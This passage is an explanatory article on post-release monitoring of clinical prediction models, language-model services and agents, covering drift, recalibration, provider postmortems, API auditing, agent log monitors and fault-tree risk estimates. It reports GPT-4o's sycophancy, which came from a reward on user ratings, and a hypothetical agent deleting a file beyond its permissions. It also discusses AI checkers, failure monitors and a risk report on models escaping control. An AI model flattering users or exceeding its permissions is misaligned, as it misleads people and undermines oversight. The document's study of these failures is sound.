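| Share of warnings that were right | 40% | 10% |

The more effectively doctors treat the patients a model flags, the less accurate the model appears. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this with a published model by changing some patients' records as if doctors had acted on its warnings. AUROC fell substantially as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's real ability to predict did not change. In another simulation, the warnings raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. As a result, the measured share of cases caught was about 40% too low, and the measured share of warnings that were correct was about 65% too low.

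Ansari and colleagues propose a correction:

true share of correct warnings = observed share − *E* / share of patients with a warning

where *E* is the change in the overall rate of sepsis that the warnings caused. In the example, *E* is −30/1,000, or −3%, and 10% of patients got a warning. The corrected figure is 10% + 3%/10%, or 40%.

*E* is hard to estimate because a hospital never sees what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. Analysts have to estimate the effect of treatment from patient records, assuming they have accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients. The corrected figures closely followed the true ones in simulations, but the method covers only one yes-or-no prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model updates its score every 15 minutes. A hospital could measure the model's accuracy directly by withholding warnings for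 randomly chosen patients, but that might put those patients at risk.

A model's warnings can also make it look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can turn a false alarm into a recorded case. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the new model came into use, which is some reassurance.

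The X-ray classifier is less exposed to the first problem because the pneumonia is already present when the patient is scanned, so later treatment doesn't change the right answer. The systems that Kopanitsa studied are more exposed because ward staff acted on their predictions of intensive care transfer and sepsis. Part of the measured decline may have occurred because staff prevented some of the predicted outcomes.

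Retraining on such records can turn an apparent fault into a real one. In the sepsis example, patients like the 100 who got warnings appear from the records to have only a 10% risk. If a retrained model learns this and warns doctors only when the risk is above 20%, it will stop flagging these patients, and without early treatment, 40 of the next 100 will develop sepsis.

Guo and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Adam and colleagues that simulated a related feedback loop, in which a model's mistakes, such as false positives, affect the labels used to train its successor. Refitting the model on all available data protected against this better than refitting it on only recent data. One likely reason is that the older labels date from before anyone used the model. The drawback is that older records may reflect outdated medical practice.

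### Recalibration and retraining

The simplest remedy is recalibration, which leaves the model alone and adjusts its predicted risks:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

Engineers estimate *a* and *b* from recent labelled cases. In the bad winter described earlier, pneumonia rises from 5% of scans to 15%, which multiplies its odds by 3.35. The right adjustment is *a* = ln 3.35 = 1.21 and *b* = 1. If Model B gave a scan a 20% chance of pneumonia, this adjustment raises it to 46%.

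Recalibration with a positive *b* leaves the ranking of scans and the AUROC unchanged. Consistent with this, every recalibration method in the studies Guo and colleagues reviewed restored calibration, but AUROC often did not improve. Refitting the whole model also improved calibration, though often no more than recalibration did.

When the ranking itself gets worse, engineers have to change the model or its inputs. At one hospital in the review that had replaced its record-keeping system, refitting a model on the previous year's data protected the model's AUROC. Having clinicians group the records by underlying medical concept also helped, but an automatic mapping of the codes did not. On Stack Exchange, retraining the classifier every three months produced a clear jump in AUROC each time.

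Recalibration takes little effort, so it makes sense to try it first. A procedure from Davis and her colleagues, which Guo and colleagues also describe, compares several updates on recent data and selects the simplest one that performs about as well as the more complex ones. It tended to select larger changes when calibration had deteriorated more and when more new data were available. However, most of the reviewed studies used logistic regression, so these results may not carry over to large neural networks. Davis's *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* reports that neural networks and random forests (models that combine many decision trees) lost less calibration than regressions.

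Engineers also have to decide when to update a model. Davis and colleagues recommend updating when performance declines rapidly, instead of relying only on annual or twice-yearly updates. A drift alarm alone is a poor reason to update, as explained earlier, and some of Vela and colleagues' models stayed accurate despite clear drift. *The impact of updated imaging software* (2025) similarly reports that after an update to the software that produces ultrasound images, some breast cancer models handled the new images well and others did not.

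The choice of training data also affects how a model's error changes over time. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its error varied more with the seasons and peaked higher. A longer history covers more conditions but also includes more outdated cases.

### Updates that break working cases

An update can improve a model on average and still make it fail on cases it used to get right. In one form of this, which Guan and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, training on new data erases what the model had learned about, for example, a rare condition.

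Suppose engineers retrain Model B, and the new version corrects 14 of its 35 daily false alarms but misses eight pneumonias that the old version caught.

| Per day | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pneumonia | 5 | 13 |
| False alarms | 35 | 21 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96.6% |
| Units of harm | 535 | 1,321 |

The harm more than doubles even though accuracy rises. Engineers can catch this before release by running both versions on the same labelled scans and examining every case that only the new version gets wrong. Guan and colleagues suggest reducing forgetting by mixing old cases into the new training data or leaving important parts of the network unchanged.

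If an update causes a problem, engineers can roll back to the previous version. Rolling back won't help if the patients or scanners have changed, because the old version will receive the same new data. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a rollback plan for every update, thresholds at which staff suspend the system, and retraining only after somebody has found the cause of the problem.

The right fix depends on why a system failed, as two cases at the Mayo Clinic show. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that its staff developed. Weekly counts showed that two of them had stopped processing scans. In one case, the description attached to a type of MR scan had changed, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm, and the team corrected the routing rule. In the other, changes to the clinic's technical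 systems had made the old routing impossible, and the team withdrew the algorithm because another model could do the same job. Retraining would have fixed neither problem, and a drift test on incoming scans would have missed both because no scans were reaching the algorithms.

Sometimes an operator has to withdraw a model quickly. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite a hospital that shut down its sepsis predictions during the pandemic after the alert rate more than doubled.

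### What the law requires and who monitors

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The version adopted in 2024 set start dates of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

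In the US, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes future updates and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA has authorised it, the maker can release those updates without a new application for each one. A plan could cover regular recalibration. Submitting a plan is optional, and significant changes outside the plan may still need a new application. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (2025), the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have agreed on five guiding principles for such plans.

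Only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models included plans for surveillance after release, according to a study by Dolin and colleagues cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*. That figure doesn't cover hospitals' own performance checks. In radiology, those checks often depend on informal feedback, occasional audits or reports of harm, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026). *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), found only 18 studies that evaluated clinical AI after its development, and only some of those followed systems in live use.

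Regular checks matter most when no person reviews the output. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists could read a random selection of the scans software has called normal. In the hospital example, a radiologist already rereads 10% of the 920 scans that Model B leaves unflagged each day. If the radiologist catches every missed pneumonia in that sample, the hospital will find about 15 in a typical month. If Model B starts missing twice as many, the count will rise to about 30. An alarm set at 23 would detect that change within a month about 92% of the time and go off by chance in about 3% of normal months.

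## How are language models and agents tracked after release?

A language model with fixed weights doesn't degrade with use, but the service around it can get worse. The developer may release a new version of the model or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. The serving software, which runs the model on many machines, may develop a fault. A tool or document may change. For example, a shop may move its price list while the assistant keeps quoting the old one. Users may also start making different requests. Suppose the assistant succeeds at 95% of everyday questions and 70% of programming tasks. If programming grows from 20% of requests to 30%, the overall success rate falls from 90% to 87.5%, even though the assistant is as good as before at both.

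Engineers have to work out which of these has happened, because the fixes differ. For example, restoring the old model won't help if the price list has moved.

### Declines that providers have explained

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several declines. The last column of the table shows the number of days from the start of each change until the company fixed or withdrew it.

| Service | What changed | Start | Days |
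|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | New version of GPT-4o flattered users | 24 April 2025 | 5 |
| Claude | Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 30 to 42 |
| Claude | Misconfigured servers corrupted answers | 25 August 2025 | 8 |
| Claude | Compiler fault affected the choice of tokens | 25 August 2025 | 10 to 18 |
| Claude Code | Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code | Software kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 15 |
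| Claude Code | New instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 4 |

The GPT-4o update went out to a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's tests before release had looked good, but none measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well, which is unsurprising because people often like being flattered. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. It noticed the problem within two days of completing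 the rollout.

Three faults in Claude in 2025 came from the serving software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the first as a routing error that initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread requests across servers then made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could drop the most probable next token.

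Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late that month. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

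In 2026, Claude Code got worse although the underlying models had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes in the product. The company first lowered the default reasoning effort to shorten long waits, after tests showed only slightly worse results. It then added a feature meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the feature delete reasoning at every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it had done things. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use all missed the bug, which affected only sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. The third change limited the length of answers. It passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them. By then, some users had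 cancelled their subscriptions, as Fortune (2026) reported.

A decline may also have no single cause. The team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, investigated complaints in October 2025 even though neither its own use of Codex nor its main product metrics showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that a bug made the model switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions. The agent also lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to free up space, which it did in a growing share of sessions. Users were also connecting more tools, although the team recommends simple setups.

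Other changes build up over several versions. In November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A training reward for that personality had favoured metaphors with creatures, and the habit spread to responses that didn't use the personality. No evaluation score fell, so OpenAI relied on people noticing the change. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it also mentioned goblins unusually often. This habit was mostly harmless, but a harmful one could spread in the same way.

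### Running the same prompts on a schedule

Engineers can run a fixed set of prompts every day or week and compare the scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a 5% false alarm rate, each run needs about

*n* = 6.2 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent prompts. For a 2-point fall from 90% to 88%, that is about 3,000. Reusing the same prompts reduces the number, because engineers can then compare results prompt by prompt. If 5% of prompts go from right to wrong and 3% go the other way, about 1,200 are enough. For agents, engineers should also repeat each task, since one that succeeds today may fail tomorrow without any change in the service.

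A fault that affects few requests is much harder to detect. Suppose accuracy was 20 points lower on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 points, and detecting that would have taken about 440,000 prompts per run. In the worst hour, with 16% affected, accuracy would have fallen by 3.2 points, and 1,200 prompts would have been enough. But by testing each group of servers separately, engineers could have detected the 20-point difference with about 50 prompts per group. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and Tibo describes evaluations on each type of hardware.

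A score can also fall because a model's default guess has changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so the original test had measured a change in the default guess.

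Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers and reported that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, so the objection may not explain the whole difference. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step, which is also a change in behavior rather than ability. Such changes can still break a product. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A developer could fix that with a line of code, whereas a loss of programming ability would require a different model.

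### Testing whether the model is the same

A company that rents a model through an API, which lets other software send the model requests, usually can't see when the provider alters it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) offers a statistical test for such changes. The company collects several answers to each prompt from both the API and a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets using maximum mean discrepancy, described earlier. Two answers count as more similar the more positions they have with the same character, measured as a share of all positions. With about ten answers per prompt, the test's median chance of detecting various alterations was 77%. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta published.

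*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks an API's answers among those from a trusted copy of the model. If the API runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. One of its tests used a version of the small model Gemma-2-9B that stores its weights at lower precision to save computing. The paper warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

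Both tests need a trusted copy, which outsiders don't have for models such as Claude or GPT. Outsiders can compare today's answers with ones they saved earlier, but the changes may be small. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes detecting these changes from detecting the substitution of one model for another. An existing tool, LLMmap, can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight prompts, but that doesn't show whether a service with an unchanged name has the same configuration as last month.

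Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the tokens in an answer, which carry more information than the text alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used them to detect changes as small as one step of further training. Identical requests can produce slightly different log probabilities, so the method has to separate real changes from this noise. To reduce cost, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for tests that need little text from the model but still raise few false alarms and miss few changes.

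As with drift alarms, an alarm from any of these tests doesn't mean the service has got worse, since the change may be a repair to the model's safety training. The tests can also miss declines that matter to users. The 2026 changes to Claude Code did not affect the API, so even a perfect test of the API would not have detected them. Users would have needed to test the whole product.

### Sampling conversations and listening to users

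Fixed prompts cover only what engineers thought to include, so a provider can also have a judge model score responses to a random sample of real requests. People need to check enough of these scores to correct for the judge's errors. Scoring each type of task separately helps distinguish a decline in the model from a shift to harder requests, like the one in the opening example.

User behaviour provides evidence without a judge. Someone who sends the same request again probably didn't like the first answer. If 5% of the assistant's million daily requests are retries, chance alone moves the daily rate by about 0.02 percentage points. A fault that doubles the retry rate for 0.8% of requests would raise the overall rate by 0.04 points. That rise is hard to distinguish from chance in one day but clear after a week, if nothing else has changed. However, weekends, holidays and new users can easily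 move the rate by more than 0.04 points.

Only some users complain, but their complaints describe what went wrong. Complaints prompted the investigations of Claude, Claude Code and Codex before the companies' tests had found a cause. The Codex team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it, and began sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It also looked for links between hourly user retention and factors such as hardware and software version. But user approval is a poor guide to failures that users find pleasant, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

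### What an agent's log should contain

An agent's final answer often doesn't show what it did. If the assistant is tidying a user's files and reports that it has finished, its log should contain at least the following.

| What to record | Example | What engineers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, instructions and software | Instructions updated on Tuesday | Whether failures began with an update |
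| Tool calls and their results | A delete command and the reply | Whether the agent or the tool went wrong |
| Memory | A saved note that one folder is disposable | Where a mistaken belief came from |
| Permissions | May delete only from Downloads | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Exposure | One task, 14 minutes, 32 tool calls | The denominator for a failure rate |
| Outcome | A signed contract is gone | Whether the task really succeeded |

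An agent's memory needs particular care because a bad note can cause failures weeks later. Pan and colleagues recommend recording where each stored item came from, what authority it carries and whether its effects can be undone. They also recommend documenting every change to a prompt, tool or workflow and retesting the affected parts.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a final answer can leave out why a run failed. Its annotators read the full logs of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those, or about 63% of all the failures, no agent acted on it. The study also found that 45% of the hand-built cases in one public collection of failed runs ended when a provider's content filter stopped the model. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had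 written, so anyone who read only that answer would have blamed the agent's reasoning.

### Detecting failures from logs

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) separates detecting that a run is abnormal from diagnosing why it failed. For detection, Dubey (2026) compared a statistical monitor with a set of fixed rules in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. The monitor learns from successful runs to predict the next step in a log, and uses CUSUM to add up its prediction errors. The rules recalculate the total in an agent's answer from the data its tools returned, and can also check that the agent made every call the task required.

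| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on good runs |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 17% |
| Recalculating the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculating and checking for missing calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

The rules produced similar results on a later batch, with no false alarms in 64 good runs. With no false alarms in 127 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.4% on the false alarm rate. However, Dubey had deliberately introduced most of the failures, and the rules suit tasks with a total to recalculate, so they would be little help in judging an agent's essay.

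The statistical monitor applies more widely but transfers badly. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it wrongly flagged 75% of the good runs. After recalibration on the new model, it reached an AUROC of 0.885. On another group's collection of agent runs, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of good runs, it caught only 4.8% of failures. Most of those failed runs ended within three steps of the first error, which left little time for evidence to accumulate.

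Early detection can help a lot when the agent can try again. Dubey restarted each flagged run from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. This recovered 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for a control that only resampled. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run.

Agents that quietly give up are harder to detect. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer service agents whose success depended on the final state of a database. A judge model given the transcripts labeled 99% of the runs as failures, and its confidence scores separated failures from successes no better than chance. One reason is that a successful run can end with the same polite handover to a person as a failed one. A detector that measured how far the agent's internal features were from those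 in successful runs did better, with an AUROC of 0.787, but only 0.624 for failures in which no tool had reported an error.

Even the better result would leave staff with many false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that if the detector wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. Those figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures. The researchers recommend using it to decide which runs people review first. The detector needs the model's internal features, which outside users of commercial models usually can't see.

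### Why field failure rates are missing

Public incident reports lack exposure figures, and the providers' accounts only partly make up for this. Anthropic published the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, but not how many of those got a worse answer or how much harm resulted. To calculate a failure rate, a provider would also need to know the outcome of each run, and an agent that stops before finishing its task may leave no error in its log.

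Frequent updates make the problem worse. Anthropic's account lists six changes to Claude Code between 4 March and 20 April 2026, including the repairs, with at most 22 days between changes. To show that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs of a single configuration, the company would have had to check 30,000 runs without finding one, or nearly 1,400 a day for 22 days. A popular agent completes far more runs than that, but a person or reliable software has to determine how each one turned out. A provider could estimate the rates of more common failures by checking a few hundred random runs of each version, then publish the results with the total number of runs. None of the accounts described here includes such an estimate.

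## Can these measurements be combined into one risk figure?

Engineers can combine failure rates into one figure for a whole system, but that figure often depends more on how the failures are connected than on how precisely each rate is measured. They usually start by drawing the connections in diagrams such as fault trees, which trace a harm back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which trace one failure forward to its possible consequences.

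### What has to fail

The assistant wrongly deletes a file ten times a day. Suppose its operator adds two AI checkers that review every delete command before it runs, and each misses 1 in 1,000 of the wrong ones. A user now loses a file this way only if the assistant makes the mistake and both checkers miss it. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins these three events. If they are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities:

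1/100,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 billion requests

At a million requests a day, that is one lost file every 274 years.

The assistant can also destroy a file by overwriting it, but the checkers review only delete commands. An OR gate joins the two routes, and engineers can add their probabilities when both are small. If the assistant wrongly overwrites a file once in 10 million requests, users will lose a file about every ten days, almost always through overwriting rather than deletion.

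Analysts look for minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures that are just enough to cause the harm. Here, a wrong overwrite is a cut set by itself, while a wrong deletion causes the harm only in combination with two other failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests prioritizing these sets when deciding what to measure and fix.

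A fault tree for an AI system usually has to treat the model as a single component. Engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and lines. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these. Its failure rate has to come from tests of the whole model.

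### When both checkers miss the same case

The figure of 274 years assumes that the checkers make unrelated mistakes. If one cause can make both of them miss the same wrong deletion, engineers call the result a common-cause failure. A simple way to allow for it is to assume that a share β of each checker's misses comes from causes that affect both:

P(both miss) ≈ β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

where *p* is each checker's miss rate. With *p* = 0.001 and β = 10%, this is 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million that independence would give.

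| Share of misses with a common cause | Both checkers miss | One file lost by deletion every |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 274 years |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 25 years |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 200 days |

A third checker would help much less than it would if misses were independent. If they were, adding it would cut the chance that all three miss to one in a billion. If the common causes affect the third checker too, the chance stays at about 1 in 10,000.

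Copies of one model seem to fail together, as in the agent experiments that Pan and colleagues cite and in Feng and colleagues' ensemble of five guard models. Neither result gives a value of β for another pair of checkers, so the operator would have to measure it.

The direct way to test whether two checkers fail independently is to run one on the cases that the other missed. Twenty such misses could be enough to show that they don't, though collecting them would take about 20,000 wrong deletions. If the checkers were independent, the chance of the second missing two or more of the 20 would be less than 1 in 5,000.

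Confirming independence is much harder. By the rule of three, the operator would need 3,000 wrong deletions that the first checker missed, all caught by the second, to show that the second still misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. Finding that many misses would take about 3 million wrong deletions, as many as testing the pair directly would. Multiplying the two miss rates avoids this testing only by assuming that the checkers miss independently.

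A second safeguard is more useful if it works differently from the first. For example, a backup that the assistant can't alter protects the file even if no model recognises the mistake.

### What follows a failure

The table below is an event tree for the five pneumonias that Model B misses each day. The shares and harm values are invented, but they average to the earlier figure of 100 units of harm per missed pneumonia. A radiologist rereads 10% of the unflagged scans, and 80% of the patients whose scans are not reread come back in time for treatment.

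| What happens next | Share | Cases a day | Harm per case | Harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist rereads the scan and finds the pneumonia | 10% | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Nobody rereads it, but the patient returns in time | 72% | 3.6 | 25 | 90 |
| Nobody rereads it, and the patient returns too late | 18% | 0.9 | 450 | 405 |

The total is 500 units a day, and fewer than one case a day causes four-fifths of it. Two changes would reduce the total without making Model B more accurate. Rereading 20% of the scans instead of 10% would reduce it to 450. If follow-up calls raised the share of patients who return in time from 80% to 90%, it would fall to about 309.

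A bow-tie diagram joins the two kinds of tree, with causes on the left of a central event and consequences on the right. In one of Touzet and colleagues' examples, the central event is people losing control of a powerful AI agent. The barriers on the left include limits on computing resources, and those on the right include shutdown procedures.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, reduce the steps after a failure to one probability:

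expected loss = P(*F*) × P(*H* | *F*, *A*) × E[*S* | *H*]

Here *F* is a failure, *H* is harm, *S* is severity and *A* is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The middle term is the chance that a failure leads to harm. If a wrong output causes harm whenever a person or system acts on it, and only then, this term equals the chance that one of them acts on it. An operator can lower this chance without improving the model, by adding a confirmation step or a faster way to stop the system.

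The split requires that automation doesn't change how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this may be untrue, for example if a highly automated system makes more decisions and so meets more unusual cases. The split also assumes that harm always starts with a failure, which leaves out the accidents that STPA is used to find, in which every part works as it should.

Their main example shows how easily such a formula can produce a meaningless number. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah use this figure as the expected loss, set propagation at 0.9 and severity at $500 million, and get a failure probability of 0.98 per software release. But $440 million was the loss from one failure, not the average loss per release. If only one release in 1,000 failed this way, the expected loss would have been $450,000.

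They also calculate that closer oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83%. That percentage depends on their assumption that oversight would reduce propagation from 0.9 to 0.15, but it is the same for any failure probability.

### Adding shared causes and new evidence

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The network can represent everything in a fault tree or an event tree, and it makes shared causes explicit.

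Engineers could add an event for a command written in a form that neither checker recognises. Suppose 1 in 10,000 wrong deletions has such a form, and both checkers miss all of these. On the rest, each independently misses 9 in 10,000. Each checker's overall miss rate is still about 1 in 1,000. But if one checker misses a command, the chance that the other misses it too rises from 0.1% to about 10%, because the first miss makes the unusual form more likely.

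The probabilities often have to come from experts because new systems have little failure data. Touzet and colleagues describe how analysts can start with an expert's estimate and update it with test results. Analysts can also account for uncertainty in the inputs by using Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a plausible value for every input, calculates the risk and repeats this thousands of times to give a range of results instead of a single figure.

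### The nuclear precedent

US regulators once argued that a reactor's physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were improbable, which required estimates of their probability.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic attempt, WASH-1400, in 1975. One technical adviser had doubted whether anyone yet knew how to do such a study. The report drew fierce criticism, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979.

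WASH-1400 found that the main contributors to accident risk were seemingly minor events, not the catastrophic failures on which regulators had concentrated. This finding held up better than the study's contested risk totals. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, developed from such events. One accident can't validate a risk model, but this one suggests that a model can identify the important ways that harm can occur even when its probability estimates are poor.

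The numbers also gave critics something specific to dispute, because the analysts had to write down previously unstated assumptions. The commission later adopted a benchmark of less than one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, or less than one per century on average for 100 reactors.

AI developers have less evidence for a combined risk figure than reactor engineers do. A reactor's pumps and valves have failure records and stay much the same for years, whereas a developer may replace a model within months.

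### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

SaferAI, a research organisation where most of Touzet's co-authors work, has tried to follow the nuclear example. It built nine models of cyber attacks in which the attackers use AI. These cover deliberate misuse and not accidental failure, but the method of combining estimates is the same. Each model calculates

annual risk = number of attacks × P(success) × harm per successful attack

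The researchers chose the nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, and by consulting four cybersecurity experts. They split the number of attacks into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and split success into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and then moving between its computers. For each factor, they first estimated a value without AI.

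They then needed to know how much AI would change each factor. Touzet and colleagues stress that an AI model's capability score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk, because it leaves out what attackers and their targets do. SaferAI used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them.

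Nine cybersecurity experts estimated an attacker's chance of completing a given step with help from an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, lower and upper bounds, and a confidence level for those bounds. The experts then discussed their disagreements and answered again. A Bayesian network and Monte Carlo simulation combined the answers.

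This process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario, so the experts fully estimated only that one. SaferAI tested whether language models could stand in for experts on the other scenarios. The researchers had not checked their risk models against real incidents, and they warned against using the estimates for decisions without further validation. They also treated the factors as independent and assumed defences would stay the same as AI improved.

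### Would experts do better without the model?

A critic of SaferAI's approach argued in a public exchange that experts would predict the total damage better if researchers asked them to estimate it directly. An expert who estimates the total can allow for interactions that a fixed formula omits. For example, attackers may launch many more attacks once these become profitable, and companies may spend more on defence once their losses mount.

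Such interactions can easily outweigh errors in the individual factors. Suppose attackers make 500 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate and nothing else changes, the total is $20 million. If the higher profits also double the number of attempts, it is $40 million. If companies instead improve their defences enough to bring the success rate back to 2%, the total returns to $10 million. Touzet and colleagues give a related example, in which a phishing attacker learns from 100 failed attempts before making the next one, so treating the attempts as independent underestimates the risk.

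SaferAI's researchers replied that, according to their experts, narrow questions are easier to answer. They cited older studies in which breaking a quantity into parts improved people's estimates, but conceded that the findings might not apply to AI. Experts who estimate only the total may also each be imagining a different attack. And a total doesn't show which step contributes most to the risk, which a company needs to know when it decides what to defend.

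The critic was unimpressed by the experts' agreement on narrow questions. If they still disagreed about the total risk, the source might be the structure of the model, which the researchers had chosen for them. The researchers accepted that their models' static structure was a serious weakness. They could add links between factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link. They hoped eventually to collect estimates for both the narrow questions and the total risk, and to use the totals to find where the detailed models were unrealistic.

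A forecasting contest could show which method predicts losses better. Researchers would randomly assign experts to estimate either the total or the separate factors for the same clearly defined attacks, record the forecasts in advance, and compare them with the next year's losses. Nine scenarios would be too few. To rule out luck, one method would have to win roughly eight of the nine comparisons, and a method that was closer 70% of the time would have only about a 20% chance of winning that many. The contest would also need reliable loss data, and it couldn't cover catastrophes that have never happened.

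Even if direct judgement estimated the total risk more accurately, the detailed model could still be the better guide to where defences would help most. A separate test would be needed to find out, such as comparing whether strengthening defences at the step the model identifies reduces losses more than strengthening them at another step. Until somebody runs these tests, the critic has the stronger argument about how to estimate the total, while SaferAI has the stronger argument about the value of breaking it down.

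### A low-risk judgement without a number

AI developers also have to judge risks for which there are no loss data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's most capable models might deliberately undermine its work or escape its control. It breaks this risk into parts, much as a fault tree would, but rates them in words. For example, it rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment, if it existed, as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

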